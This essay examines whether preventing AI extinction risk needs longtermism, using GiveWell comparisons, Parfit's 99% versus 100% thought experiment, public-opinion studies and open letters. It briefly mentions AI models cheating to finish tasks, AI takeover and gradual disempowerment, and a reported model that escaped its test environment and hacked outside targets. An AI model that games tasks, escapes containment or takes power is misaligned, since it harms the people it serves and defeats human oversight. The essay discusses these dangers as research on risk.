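The deaths of living people are reason enough to prevent extinction, but extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe. *X-risk Mitigation Does Actually Require Longtermism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that present deaths readily justify preventing only that kind. The others include bad values that become permanent, an irreversible loss of technology, and anything else that stops humanity from ever reaching technological maturity. The essay proposes adding stagnation. All of these are existential catastrophes because of the potential they destroy, so the essay concludes that preventing existential risk is "inherently a longtermist prospect". It concedes that extinction has attracted most of the attention and funding.

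### Catastrophes that leave people alive

The conclusion doesn't follow from the definition. We call an injury career-ending because of what it prevents later, but it also hurts at the time. Someone replied to the essay that an irreversible loss of technology would likewise be terrible for the people who lived through it.

A permanent dictatorship would also be terrible for future generations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains how AI could make a dictatorship last. A regime can never be sure that its human supporters will stay loyal, but it could make AI supporters permanently loyal, and a world government with no rival states might then survive for an extremely long time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* cautions that concentrated power isn't a catastrophe in itself, so anyone who predicts that it will lead to one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and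 why nothing corrects it.

Suppose the regime did become harmful, and life was half as good for everyone now alive over an average of 40 remaining years. They would lose the equivalent of 160 billion years of life, as much as if the regime had killed four billion of them at the start. Someone who counts only living people therefore has a strong reason to prevent this, but no reason to care whether the regime falls when the last of those people dies or continues for a million years. A longtermist would consider a million years of it about 10,000 times worse than a hundred years.

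This affects which precautions seem worth taking. A safeguard that made the regime likely to fall after 150 years would have no value to living people, except through their concern for their descendants. Another reply to the essay suggests that such concern is usually enough, because most longtermist projects require caring only about our grandchildren or great-grandchildren, and the rest perhaps about the next thousand years. That may be true, but caring about the next thousand years goes well beyond the present-generation argument that AI extinction risk deserves major action because of the people alive today.

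Losing control to AI could also harm living people without killing them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how this could happen without any sudden jump in AI's abilities. AI would gradually displace people from the economy and government, and economic power would shape regulation, which would produce more economic power. People might eventually be unable even to feed and protect themselves. In a milder version, AI systems would run the world competently and keep everyone comfortable. Living people would then lose much less, unless they minded losing power itself. They would also lose little if technology stopped improving and living standards stayed where they are today. The essay is right about cases like these, because most of the loss falls on people who don't exist yet.

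### Why longtermists now worry less about extinction

Longtermists have been paying more attention to these other catastrophes. Hutchinson (2026) recalls in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* that a decade ago, people who wanted the universe to flourish trillions of years from now mostly tried to prevent events that would kill everyone. They now work more often on dangers such as extreme concentration of power.

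Some of her explanations would justify the change. Alignment looks more promising than it did, because language models can interpret vague requests and tend to go wrong in ways people can understand, such as cheating to finish a task. AI has progressed slowly enough for ambitious people to plan how to control it, but too quickly for governments to adapt. The US federal government has become unusually opposed to AI safety laws and less respectful of the separation of powers.

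Hutchinson isn't sure that these reasons are enough. The effects of extinction would clearly last indefinitely, whereas those of most actions fade within years or centuries. Dictatorships have often ended when the dictator died. AI might allow dictators to live forever, but new technology has also tended to shift the balance of power. She suspects that longtermists are partly responding to social pressures, since many of their allies find concentrated power a more plausible danger than extinction.

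MacAskill replied that AI safety is about who guides the future, not whether there is one. He thinks there is less than a 1% chance that some event by 2100 will permanently prevent life from Earth from spreading to the stars. He reasons that an AI that took over would spread there itself, and that if a plague killed every human, another technological species would probably evolve. He puts the chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation above 50%. The 1% estimate covers only extinction without successors, so it excludes the risk that an AI will kill the people alive today and replace them.

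MacAskill also thinks that if AI took power from humanity, the chance that humans would still exist after 2100 would be more than 50%, and maybe 80% or higher. Present civilisation needs only about one part in ten trillion of the solar system's resources, so a few AIs with a slight motive, such as nostalgia or an old promise, would be enough to keep some people alive. Another participant in the discussion thought there were compelling arguments that extinction was the most likely outcome. Even if MacAskill is right, the survivors could be a small population that included very few of us.

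His estimate matters more to the present-generation argument than to longtermism. If we apply the 80% to Ord's 10% existential risk from AI, the risk of extinction falls to 2%, and expected deaths could fall by as much as four-fifths. The estimate should reassure a longtermist much less, because an AI with the wrong goals would still control the future.

MacAskill offered some evidence that priorities have changed. In a survey at a summit in February 2026, he asked people where they would send one more highly capable person. The 16 who answered ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably biased. The ranking also doesn't show that the respondents consider misaligned AI the smaller danger. An extra person may be more useful in a field with fewer resources, and MacAskill thinks AI safety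 already gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as work on the concentration of power.

If the fear of AI extinction came mainly from longtermism, it would be surprising for committed longtermists to turn to other dangers while the fear spread among everyone else. But part of the apparent change may be that, as another participant suggested, the people who care most about extinction have stopped calling themselves longtermists.

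### Parfit's comparison

Leaving out future generations also changes how extinction compares with disasters that almost cause it. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared a nuclear war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone, and thought that the last 1% of deaths made a far greater difference than the first 99%.

His reason was how much history might still be to come. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If we compare that possible history to a day, he wrote, only a fraction of a second has passed. Classical utilitarians would agree with him because of the happiness that extinction would prevent. He thought people who see little value in the sum of happiness, but a great deal in science, art and moral progress, would also agree, because the highest achievements would come in future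 centuries. He had particular hopes for non-religious ethics, which many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

Someone who leaves out future generations can't appeal to either group's reason. Parfit (2017) later considered the principle that an act can't be wrong if it would be worse for no one. It implies that we could all choose to have no children, and so end human history, without acting wrongly. Parfit called this and similar principles "deeply mistaken".

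The disagreement affects which programmes a government should fund. Suppose it can fund only one of two. The first lowers the chance of the 99% war by 1.1 percentage points, and the second lowers the chance of the 100% war by 1 point. With 8 billion people alive, the first saves about 87 million lives in expectation and the second saves 80 million. Someone who counts only the living should therefore choose the first, which does nothing about extinction. Matthew Rendall quotes an estimate that the 100% war would be "something like a million times worse" than the 99% war. On that estimate, the second programme would be far better even if it were a thousand times less effective. Longtermists value refuges for the same reason, because refuges could prevent extinction.

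Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10% and from nuclear war at 0.1%, which makes AI a hundred times as dangerous by that measure. The gap is much smaller when only people alive today count. Ord also estimates a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war, which Shulman and Thornley assume would kill at least five billion people. That means 250 million expected deaths, compared with 800 million from AI if every AI catastrophe kills everyone, so AI is only about three times as dangerous to living people. If 80% of AI catastrophes killed no one, the expected deaths from AI would fall to 160 million, fewer than from nuclear war.

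### Extinction risk and malaria

A donor with $1 billion could also spend it on preventing malaria. GiveWell looks for the charities that save or improve the most lives per dollar. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, estimates that its recommended programmes save a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (mosquito nets). At a round figure of $5,000, $1 billion saves 200,000 lives. To save as many in expectation, $1 billion of spending on AI safety has to lower the risk of extinction by

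$$\frac{200{,}000}{8{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.0025\%,$$

or 0.0025 percentage points. The table shows what happens if it achieves more or less than that.

| Cut in extinction risk from $1 billion | Expected lives saved | Cost per life | Lives saved compared with a health charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 8 million | $125 | 40 times as many |
| 0.01 points | 800,000 | $1,250 | 4 times as many |
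| 0.0025 points | 200,000 | $5,000 | The same |
| 0.001 points | 80,000 | $12,500 | Two-fifths as many |
| 0.0001 points | 8,000 | $125,000 | One twenty-fifth as many |

Counting lives rather than years of life slightly favours AI safety, because malaria mostly kills young children. If each child saved has 60 years ahead, and the average person alive today has 40, the break-even point in years of life is 0.00375 points. It is higher still if the danger is decades away.

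Matching a health charity is much harder for AI safety spending than passing a government's cost-benefit test. On Shulman and Thornley's assumptions, the spending passes that test if each $1 billion lowers the risk by about 0.0002 percentage points, about a thirteenth of the reduction needed to match the charity. Greaves and MacAskill's suggested lower bound, 0.001 percentage points per $1 billion, lies between the two. If that figure is accurate, the US government should pay for AI safety, but a donor who wants to save as many people alive today as possible should buy mosquito nets.

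Lifland is more optimistic about AI safety in *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*. He uses an estimate from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that an extra $100 million a year could reduce AI risk by 1%. If the spending lasts 30 years and the risk starts at 10%, then $3 billion lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, at a cost of $375 per life saved. He estimates the cost per life at $1,250 for preventing nuclear war and $4,500 for global health. By these figures, AI safety is twelve times as cost-effective as global health, but Lifland treats the two as roughly equal because the estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 100.

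Scott Alexander had argued that the choice was unlikely to arise in practice. A one in a million chance of preventing extinction is worth about 7,000 lives, which health charities could save for $30 million, and he thought that $30 million spent on preventing extinction could probably buy a much better chance than that. Lifland wasn't convinced, noting that $30 million for a one in a million chance is the same rate as $3 billion for a 0.01 percentage point cut in extinction risk, which is close to the break-even point in the table.

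### Lewis's estimate

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a similar calculation with more cautious assumptions. The world then had 7.6 billion people, with an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would take an average of 32.5 years of life from each person, or 247 billion years in total. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction from all causes, spread evenly over the century, and that spending $1 billion every year would reduce it to 0.99%. Each $1 billion then lowers the risk by about 0.0001 percentage points, as in the last row of the table. His model gave an average cost of $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range from $1,500 to $26,000.

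That average looks too high, because Lewis also says that $1 billion would save about 330,000 years of life in expectation, or about $3,000 per year of life. He probably got the higher figure by averaging the cost across many simulated cases, and a few cases in which the money achieves almost nothing can raise such an average a great deal. The lower figure is the relevant one for a donor who wants to save as many years as possible, but it is still about thirty times what a good global health charity spends to save a year of life. Lewis accepts that preventing extinction is unlikely to be the best cause for someone with a person-affecting view. He argues only that it is a good one, since it compares well with additional health spending in rich countries.

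One of Lewis's readers had estimated a cost of $125 per life, about a thousandth of what Lewis's assumptions imply. The reader put the risk from AI at 10% over 50 years, ten times Lewis's figure, and supposed that a single payment of $1 billion would remove 1% of that risk. Lewis assumed that the same proportional cut would take $1 billion every year for a century. These tenfold and hundredfold differences account for the whole gap. As Lewis observed, such disagreements are about facts, not population ethics.

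Another reader thought Lewis had undervalued the work, because measures against extinction also prevent lesser disasters and so might be ten times as valuable to living people. That is plausible for pandemics, since the same precautions can stop both mild and catastrophic ones. It is less clear for AI, where research on controlling a superintelligence might do little about problems such as AI-assisted fraud.

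Person-affecting views also differ over whom to count. Some count only people alive now, so they give a danger less weight the later it arrives. Others also count future people who will exist whatever we do, which would explain why it is wrong to plant a bomb with a thousand-year timer. Shulman replied that small events change who gets conceived, so our choices affect which people will exist in the future. If he is right, almost no one alive when the bomb goes off would have existed whatever we did, and the second kind of view can't explain why planting it is wrong.

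Some people who deny that creating happy lives is good still think that creating miserable ones is bad. If they count all the suffering that future people and animals might endure but none of the happiness, they may have to regard extinction as a benefit. They could still object to killing eight billion people on the grounds that killing is wrong, even if extinction would reduce total suffering. The present-generation argument therefore works best for people who leave future lives out altogether.

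### Where living people stop being enough

Whether AI safety should have priority over malaria depends on how large the risk is and how much of it a given sum can remove. The table shows how high the risk has to be for AI safety spending to match a health charity that saves a life for $5,000, counting only the 8 billion people alive today.

| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Extinction risk needed to match the charity |
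|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 0.33% | 0.75% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |
| 0.01% | 25% |

Lifland's assumption amounts to a share of 0.33% and Lewis's to 0.01%. If the risk of extinction is 10%, Lifland's assumption implies that AI safety saves about thirteen times as many lives as the charity, while Lewis's implies that it saves only two-fifths as many.

The share will probably shrink as people spend more. A writer for 80,000 Hours, replying to Lifland, expected total spending on existential risk to reach at least tens of billions of dollars over the next few decades. Further donations would then probably achieve 10 to 100 times less than the first billion did. That would raise Lifland's cost per life from $375 to between $3,750 and $37,500, and most of that range is higher than a health charity's cost per life. Someone who counts only the living might therefore fund the best AI safety research first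 and then switch to malaria prevention.

Giving some weight to future generations would justify continuing for longer. On Lewis's assumptions, AI safety would match the health charity if the loss of all future generations were 24 times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive. On Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, the loss would only have to be one and a half times as bad. In Thorstad's model, with a constant risk of 20% per century, it is about four times as bad, which is enough on Greaves and MacAskill's bound but not on Lewis's assumptions. So even a future that Thorstad considers far too short to support longtermists' usual claims could change a donor's decision. In the comments on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, the writer for 80,000 Hours thought that "moderate weight on longtermism" would make existential risk the top priority.

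Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, takes a similar view in *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*. He thinks the risks from advanced AI are so large and so neglected that they would be worth focusing on even on modest estimates of how many people they affect. He is less convinced that such risks would be worth working on if they were very small.

If the risk is 0.01%, LeCun's upper limit, $1 billion would have to eliminate a quarter of it to match a health charity, and it is hard to believe that any research programme could do that. Someone who valued the future a million times as much as the present generation would need the money to eliminate only one four-millionth of the risk. People who think the risk is that small therefore do need longtermism to justify giving it priority.

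## Surveys and experiments on extinction and warnings about it

Parfit expected most people to disagree with him about the last 1% of deaths. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested a version of his comparison by asking 257 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. As expected, most participants (213) ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. The researchers then asked those 213 whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. Only 50 (23%) chose the second, which the researchers call finding extinction "uniquely bad".

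About a thousand other British participants answered one of four variations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In the third, the outcomes were the original ones, but the researchers asked participants to remember that in the long term humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe and have a long future, whereas extinction would leave it with none. In the fourth, humanity would eventually enjoy a very long future without war, crime or depression if it survived. The researchers repeated the whole experiment with 855 Americans, and the first and last versions with 196 Oxford students and 71 people who named existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the share in each group who found extinction uniquely bad.

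| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People devoted to existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect what would follow. The reminder roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit, which supports this conclusion. But at least half of those who read it still thought the first 80% of deaths made the bigger difference, so neglect of the future can't be the whole explanation. The reminder may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted. The version with the very good future added that extinction would destroy all human knowledge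 and culture, so some participants may have been thinking of that loss, as Scheffler does, rather than of the happy lives that would never be lived.

The percentages exclude everyone who didn't give the expected ranking. This matters most for the Oxford students, because about a third of those who saw the original version were excluded.

We also can't infer from answers to this question how many people hold an equivalence view. If badness rises in proportion to deaths, the first difference is 80% of the loss of everyone alive, and the second is the remaining 20% plus the value of the lost future. The second is greater only if the lost future is worth more than 60% of the loss of everyone alive. Someone who valued it at 50% would hold a further-loss view but give the same answer as an equivalence theorist. Someone who valued it at 100% would find extinction uniquely bad, but would still value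 the future far less than longtermists, who often value it at a million times the present generation or more.

The last column gives some support to critics who say that people working on existential risk have unusual values. However, the researchers recruited this group partly through an effective altruism newsletter, and the 86% figure is based on only 28 of them. The result also concerns how bad extinction would be, and doesn't show that these people overestimate its probability.

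### Bad, but not the top priority

In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad at all. In two American samples, of 185 and 251 people, and a Chinese sample of 143, between 66% and 70% said it would. In an American sample from the 2019 study, 78% had said so, but those participants could only choose between "bad" and "not bad". Coleman and colleagues also offered "neither good nor bad", which 21% to 27% chose. They didn't repeat the comparison between 80% and 100%, so their results neither confirm nor undermine the table above.

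In the first American sample, the strongest reasons for thinking extinction would be bad included the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of the people dying. People who see such a list apparently endorse reasons from both sides of the philosophical dispute.

Respondents' priorities depend heavily on how researchers ask about them. In the first American sample, 63% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's "very highest priority". When the second American sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes. The median American in the first sample put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, but said it would have to be 30% for reducing the risk to deserve top priority. The Chinese medians were 15% and 40%.

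Disregard for future generations can't fully explain these answers. A 5% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which seems to matter more than law and order even to someone who counts only the living. Participants may doubt that spending would lower the risk by much, although 92% of the first sample thought humanity could lower it at least slightly.

Coleman and colleagues tested a way of changing people's priorities in an experiment with 1,000 Americans. Before asking how likely human extinction would have to be for preventing it to become society's top priority, they asked half of the participants the same question about the death of everyone in a city of a million. This was meant to highlight how much worse extinction would be, and it lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. But the two groups answered almost identically when they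 chose between spending on extinction risk and spending on things like healthcare and education.

In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. The training affected neither their threshold nor their priorities, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction to 5%, compared with 12% among untrained participants. This is discouraging for both longtermists and supporters of the present-generation argument, since both rely on this kind of multiplication. A longer course might work better, as might one about AI in particular, since these experiments dealt with extinction from any cause.

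### Warnings and concern about present harms

If the distraction argument is right, people who hear about extinction will care less about the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this between February and June 2024, with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read five about AI's immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics.

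Participants then rated AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and its benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

The catastrophic headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They didn't reduce ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm. If anything, those ratings rose, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, though the June increase could easily be due to chance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. In June, participants in every group, including the one that had just read about catastrophe, thought immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

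One result did fit the distraction argument. In May, readers of the catastrophic headlines rated the *impact* of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction. In June, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The June result is probably more reliable because that experiment had more participants, and each rated every statement instead of one chosen at random.

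These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals stop worrying about bias or job losses. But participants could give every danger a high rating, while an editor with one front page, a legislature with time for one AI bill, or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose among them. The control group also read nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may take the place of one about algorithmic discrimination. And five headlines in one sitting may not have the same effect as years of news coverage.

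*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction. It counts the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but says they leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was more cautious than the title of her article, saying that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems. Testing the institutional version of the argument would require following grants, news stories or bills over time and estimating what would have happened without the warnings.

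### Longtermist and present-day framings

If most people care more about immediate deaths than about the lost future, campaigners might expect a warning about the danger to people alive today to persuade more of them than a longtermist warning. The best evidence on this comes from three pilot surveys by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reported in *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* ("EA" is effective altruism).

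One survey asked about 2,100 American adults how much they liked various ideas. Some saw only a name, some only a description, and some both. Longtermism did poorly in all three cases, and participants most often picked it as the item they liked least. Its description referred to influencing a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". People were much more positive about "global catastrophic risk reduction", whose description listed pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technologies.

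In another survey, about 1,200 British adults gave AI safety an average score of 6.00 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.95 for global catastrophic risk reduction and 4.75 for longtermism. At those scores, a randomly chosen person has roughly a 78% chance of preferring AI safety to longtermism. Longtermism also came last when participants chose which topic they wanted to learn more about.

These differences are large, but the surveys measured what people like, not what persuades them. They also compared a moral view with practical projects, and people may prefer a project because it is concrete. People may also dislike any word ending in "ism". Someone who dislikes longtermism as a movement might still be moved by the thought that AI could prevent their great-grandchildren from being born.

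There is also some contrary evidence, but it is second-hand. A commenter on the forum post *Long termism vs existential risk* reports that in earlier tests by Rethink Priorities, the educated public responded about equally well to longtermism and existential risk, and less well to AI risk. Intuitions about how the public will respond are also unreliable. Rethink Priorities set up six prediction markets, in which people bet on results from the pilots before seeing them, and four favoured the wrong answer. For example, the bettors wrongly expected the British public to prefer effective giving to AI safety.

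A warning about extinction can fail even if it never mentions the far future. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents chose the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second-lowest in most demographic groups. This method measures only relative appeal, so a message can come last and still persuade some people. The researchers work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, and they recommend building public support around everyday harms.

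They blame the low score partly on people's reluctance to think about their own deaths, though they admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. If they are right, the present-generation argument could be less persuasive than a longtermist one, because it implies that listeners themselves may die. But messages about weapons of mass destruction presumably bring death to mind as well, and they did better than messages about existential risk, perhaps because people find the threat of a bomb easier to believe.

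Focus groups also suggest that the main obstacle is getting people to believe the warnings. *AI message testing August 2026* (Engagious, 2026) describes two rounds of discussions with American conservatives and liberals, who registered their reactions to a script as they listened. The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. The August script instead described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face. The August groups took the warnings more seriously than the July groups, who had heard similar ones as conjecture. Engagious also changed other parts of the script and gives no sample size, so this comparison is only suggestive. In July, participants supported all six proposed safety policies whether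 or not they worried about catastrophe.

None of these tests compares a longtermist warning about AI with one about people alive today, and no such comparison seems to have been published. It wouldn't be hard for researchers to give two randomly chosen groups the same account of how AI might cause extinction, tell one that extinction would kill everyone now alive and the other that it would prevent all future generations from existing, and then measure each group's support for a particular law. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) points out that research on how people change their minds about AI extinction is scarce in general.

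### Reasons for disagreeing about AI

People who reject warnings about AI extinction don't usually cite the value of future people. Rethink Priorities asked a sample of Americans whether they agreed with the May 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and why. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 36% of those who disagreed said other problems, such as climate change, mattered more, 23% denied that AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it wasn't a threat yet. Some gave more than one reason. None of the themes the researchers list concerns future generations. But the statement didn't mention future generations either, so participants had little reason to bring them up.

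Experts give similar reasons at greater length. *Why They Disagree* (released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026), by Özgecan Koçak and two colleagues, analyses what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-running interview series about technology and science, said about AI between 2018 and 2026. It uses language models to break each opinion into a chain of premises and sort the premises into five types: claims about present facts, forecasts, claims about causes, definitions and values. The models also filled in premises that speakers left unstated.

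The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. They found 7,526 pairs that contradicted each other. To avoid counting the same dispute repeatedly, they separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if a root disagreement were resolved. On average, the root disagreements in a pair divided as follows.

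| Type of root disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Causes | 40% |
| Forecasts | 26% |
| Present facts | 19% |
| Values | 11% |
| Definitions (remainder) | 4% |

The disputes are mainly about what AI will do and how, and only slightly about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the danger are at opposite extremes, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. LeCun expects well-behaved AI systems to keep dangerous ones in check, while Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.

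The 11% covers every kind of disagreement about values, so disagreements about future people make up at most 11% and probably much less. The method can detect conflicts over values, since these accounted for about a third of the disagreements in debates about AI companions. An earlier project that brought opposing experts together for months also found that they differed mainly over causes and forecasts.

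However, podcast guests aren't a random sample of experts, and they may not give all their reasons in an interview. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted chains and had no reservations about 196, but this doesn't show that the models classified the disagreements correctly. The study compares people who think AI is dangerous with people who think it isn't, so it might miss a dispute between two people who agree that the risk is 1% but disagree about whether to spend the next billion dollars on AI safety or malaria. Future generations matter most in that kind of dispute.

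*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports a survey in which the AI experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. This may explain some of the disagreement between forecasts, but people may also study AI safety because they are already worried.

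## Whether merging the two views has cost AI risk campaigns allies

People can have good reasons to fear extinction from AI without being longtermists. Some campaigners think that many such people have stayed away from work they would otherwise support because they reject longtermism and others present AI extinction risk as a longtermist cause, or they hear it as one. A participant in the 2022 discussion *Long termism vs existential risk* wanted AI risk to be a "broad tent" for this reason, fearing that people who accepted the arguments about AI would lose interest if they first heard about it as an abstract problem concerning $10^{30}$ future people.

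Merging the two views has lost a campaign an ally only if that person would have joined had nobody linked AI extinction risk to longtermism. Finding people who reject both longtermism and the campaigns doesn't show this. Gebru rejects both, but she would probably reject the campaigns anyway, because she regards talk of superintelligence as hype. An opponent of AI regulation may also use "longtermist" as an insult without ever having been a potential supporter.

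### Alexander and MacAskill on the label

Scott Alexander started the 2022 discussion because effective altruists were increasingly using the language of longtermism in their branding. He argued that in practice the label rarely adds value and might subtract it. He cited a forecast that gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If that is right, unaligned AI might kill anyone now under about 50, along with everyone they know. Campaigners can warn people about this directly, without asking them to care about their descendants in the year 30,000.

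When talking to non-philosophers, Alexander preferred to discuss existential risk rather than longtermism. This avoids the complaint that the speaker is neglecting people who suffer today, and it directs objections to the question that most needs an answer, whether we are likely to die soon. But he thought philosophers whose real motive is longtermism should say so.

MacAskill replied that effective altruists should promote both ideas and see which caught on, but he leaned towards longtermism, in its weaker form, because it was closer to what he fundamentally believed. He also doubted that the label was unpopular. Most of the early coverage of his book *What We Owe the Future* had been positive, and its critics mainly objected to Elon Musk's endorsement, the movement's billionaires and utilitarianism. In his experience, it was AI risk that many people hated, because they associated it with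 "tech bros" or doomsday cults. He cited early message tests in support, but another participant pointed out that two of the three most successful messages emphasised risk much more than longtermism.

MacAskill's better argument is that people who promote a means instead of their real goal may find that their supporters choose a different means. For example, someone who gives up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which doesn't help a campaigner who wanted fewer animals to suffer. Similarly, someone who cares about AI only for the sake of people alive today may decide that its benefits outweigh the danger and want companies to build it faster. Bostrom made a detailed case of this kind four years later in his paper on the timing of superintelligence. MacAskill also feared that if AI progress slowed, these supporters would drift away and the people who had warned of imminent death would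 lose credibility.

Other participants thought that longtermism could attract allies as well as repel them. One, who often talked to newcomers, found it easier to interest them in future generations than to convince them that AI might kill them personally. Another noted that appealing to listeners' own lives works only if the risk is roughly 1% or more, whereas a longtermist would still consider a risk of one in a thousand extremely important. A psychology professor expected hopeful visions of the future to appeal to some religious and conservative people, but thought that talk of a posthuman future would put them off. So even if the label has driven some people away, it may have brought in others, and the campaigns have lost out overall only if the first group is larger or more useful.

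### Four public statements

Since 2023, four widely publicised statements have shown who is willing to publicly support action on advanced AI. None of them gives the loss of future generations as its reason.

| Statement | Request | Dangers mentioned | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Automated jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control of civilisation | More than 30,000 |
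| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Extinction | More than 350 at publication |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on developing superintelligence until certain conditions are met | Economic obsolescence, loss of freedom, extinction and others | More than 50,000 |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Government help in developing the tools to slow AI down | AI development that outruns human understanding and control | 1,224 within about a day |

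The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote the pause letter after consulting Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The letter argues that "unelected tech leaders" shouldn't decide whether to automate all jobs or create minds that might replace us, in a passage reproduced in Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the first 1,100 signatories. The total eventually passed 30,000, according to *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024).

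The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and others. They objected within days, in a reply published by DAIR (2023). They called longtermism a "dangerous ideology" that ignores actual harms, and weren't surprised that a longtermist organisation had produced such a letter. But they supported some of its recommendations, such as watermarks to distinguish real media from synthetic media, and agreed with its point about unelected tech leaders. They wanted laws, rather than a pause, that would make companies disclose their training data and model architectures and take responsibility for what their products do.

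This reply is the best evidence that the association with longtermism has lost campaigns allies, since its authors shared some of the letter's aims and criticised longtermism by name. But they also thought the letter misused their work to support the wrong policy, and that would probably have been enough to turn them against it without longtermism. In Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash*, Gebru complains that the letter used their paper as evidence that AI systems have "human-competitive intelligence", when the paper had called such claims one of the technology's biggest harms. Bender denied that anyone had built a "digital mind" or was trying to. Mitchell thought it was unclear which systems counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that the letter's account of AI benefited the institute's supporters. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, which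 quotes her, notes that Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute.

The dispute also shows a limit to Alexander's advice, since leaving future generations out of a letter may not help much if readers already associate its sponsor with longtermism. The pause letter didn't appeal to the far future, but critics knew who had organised it. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres argued that longtermists had promoted AGI as humanity's saviour and were now panicking because companies were building it too quickly.

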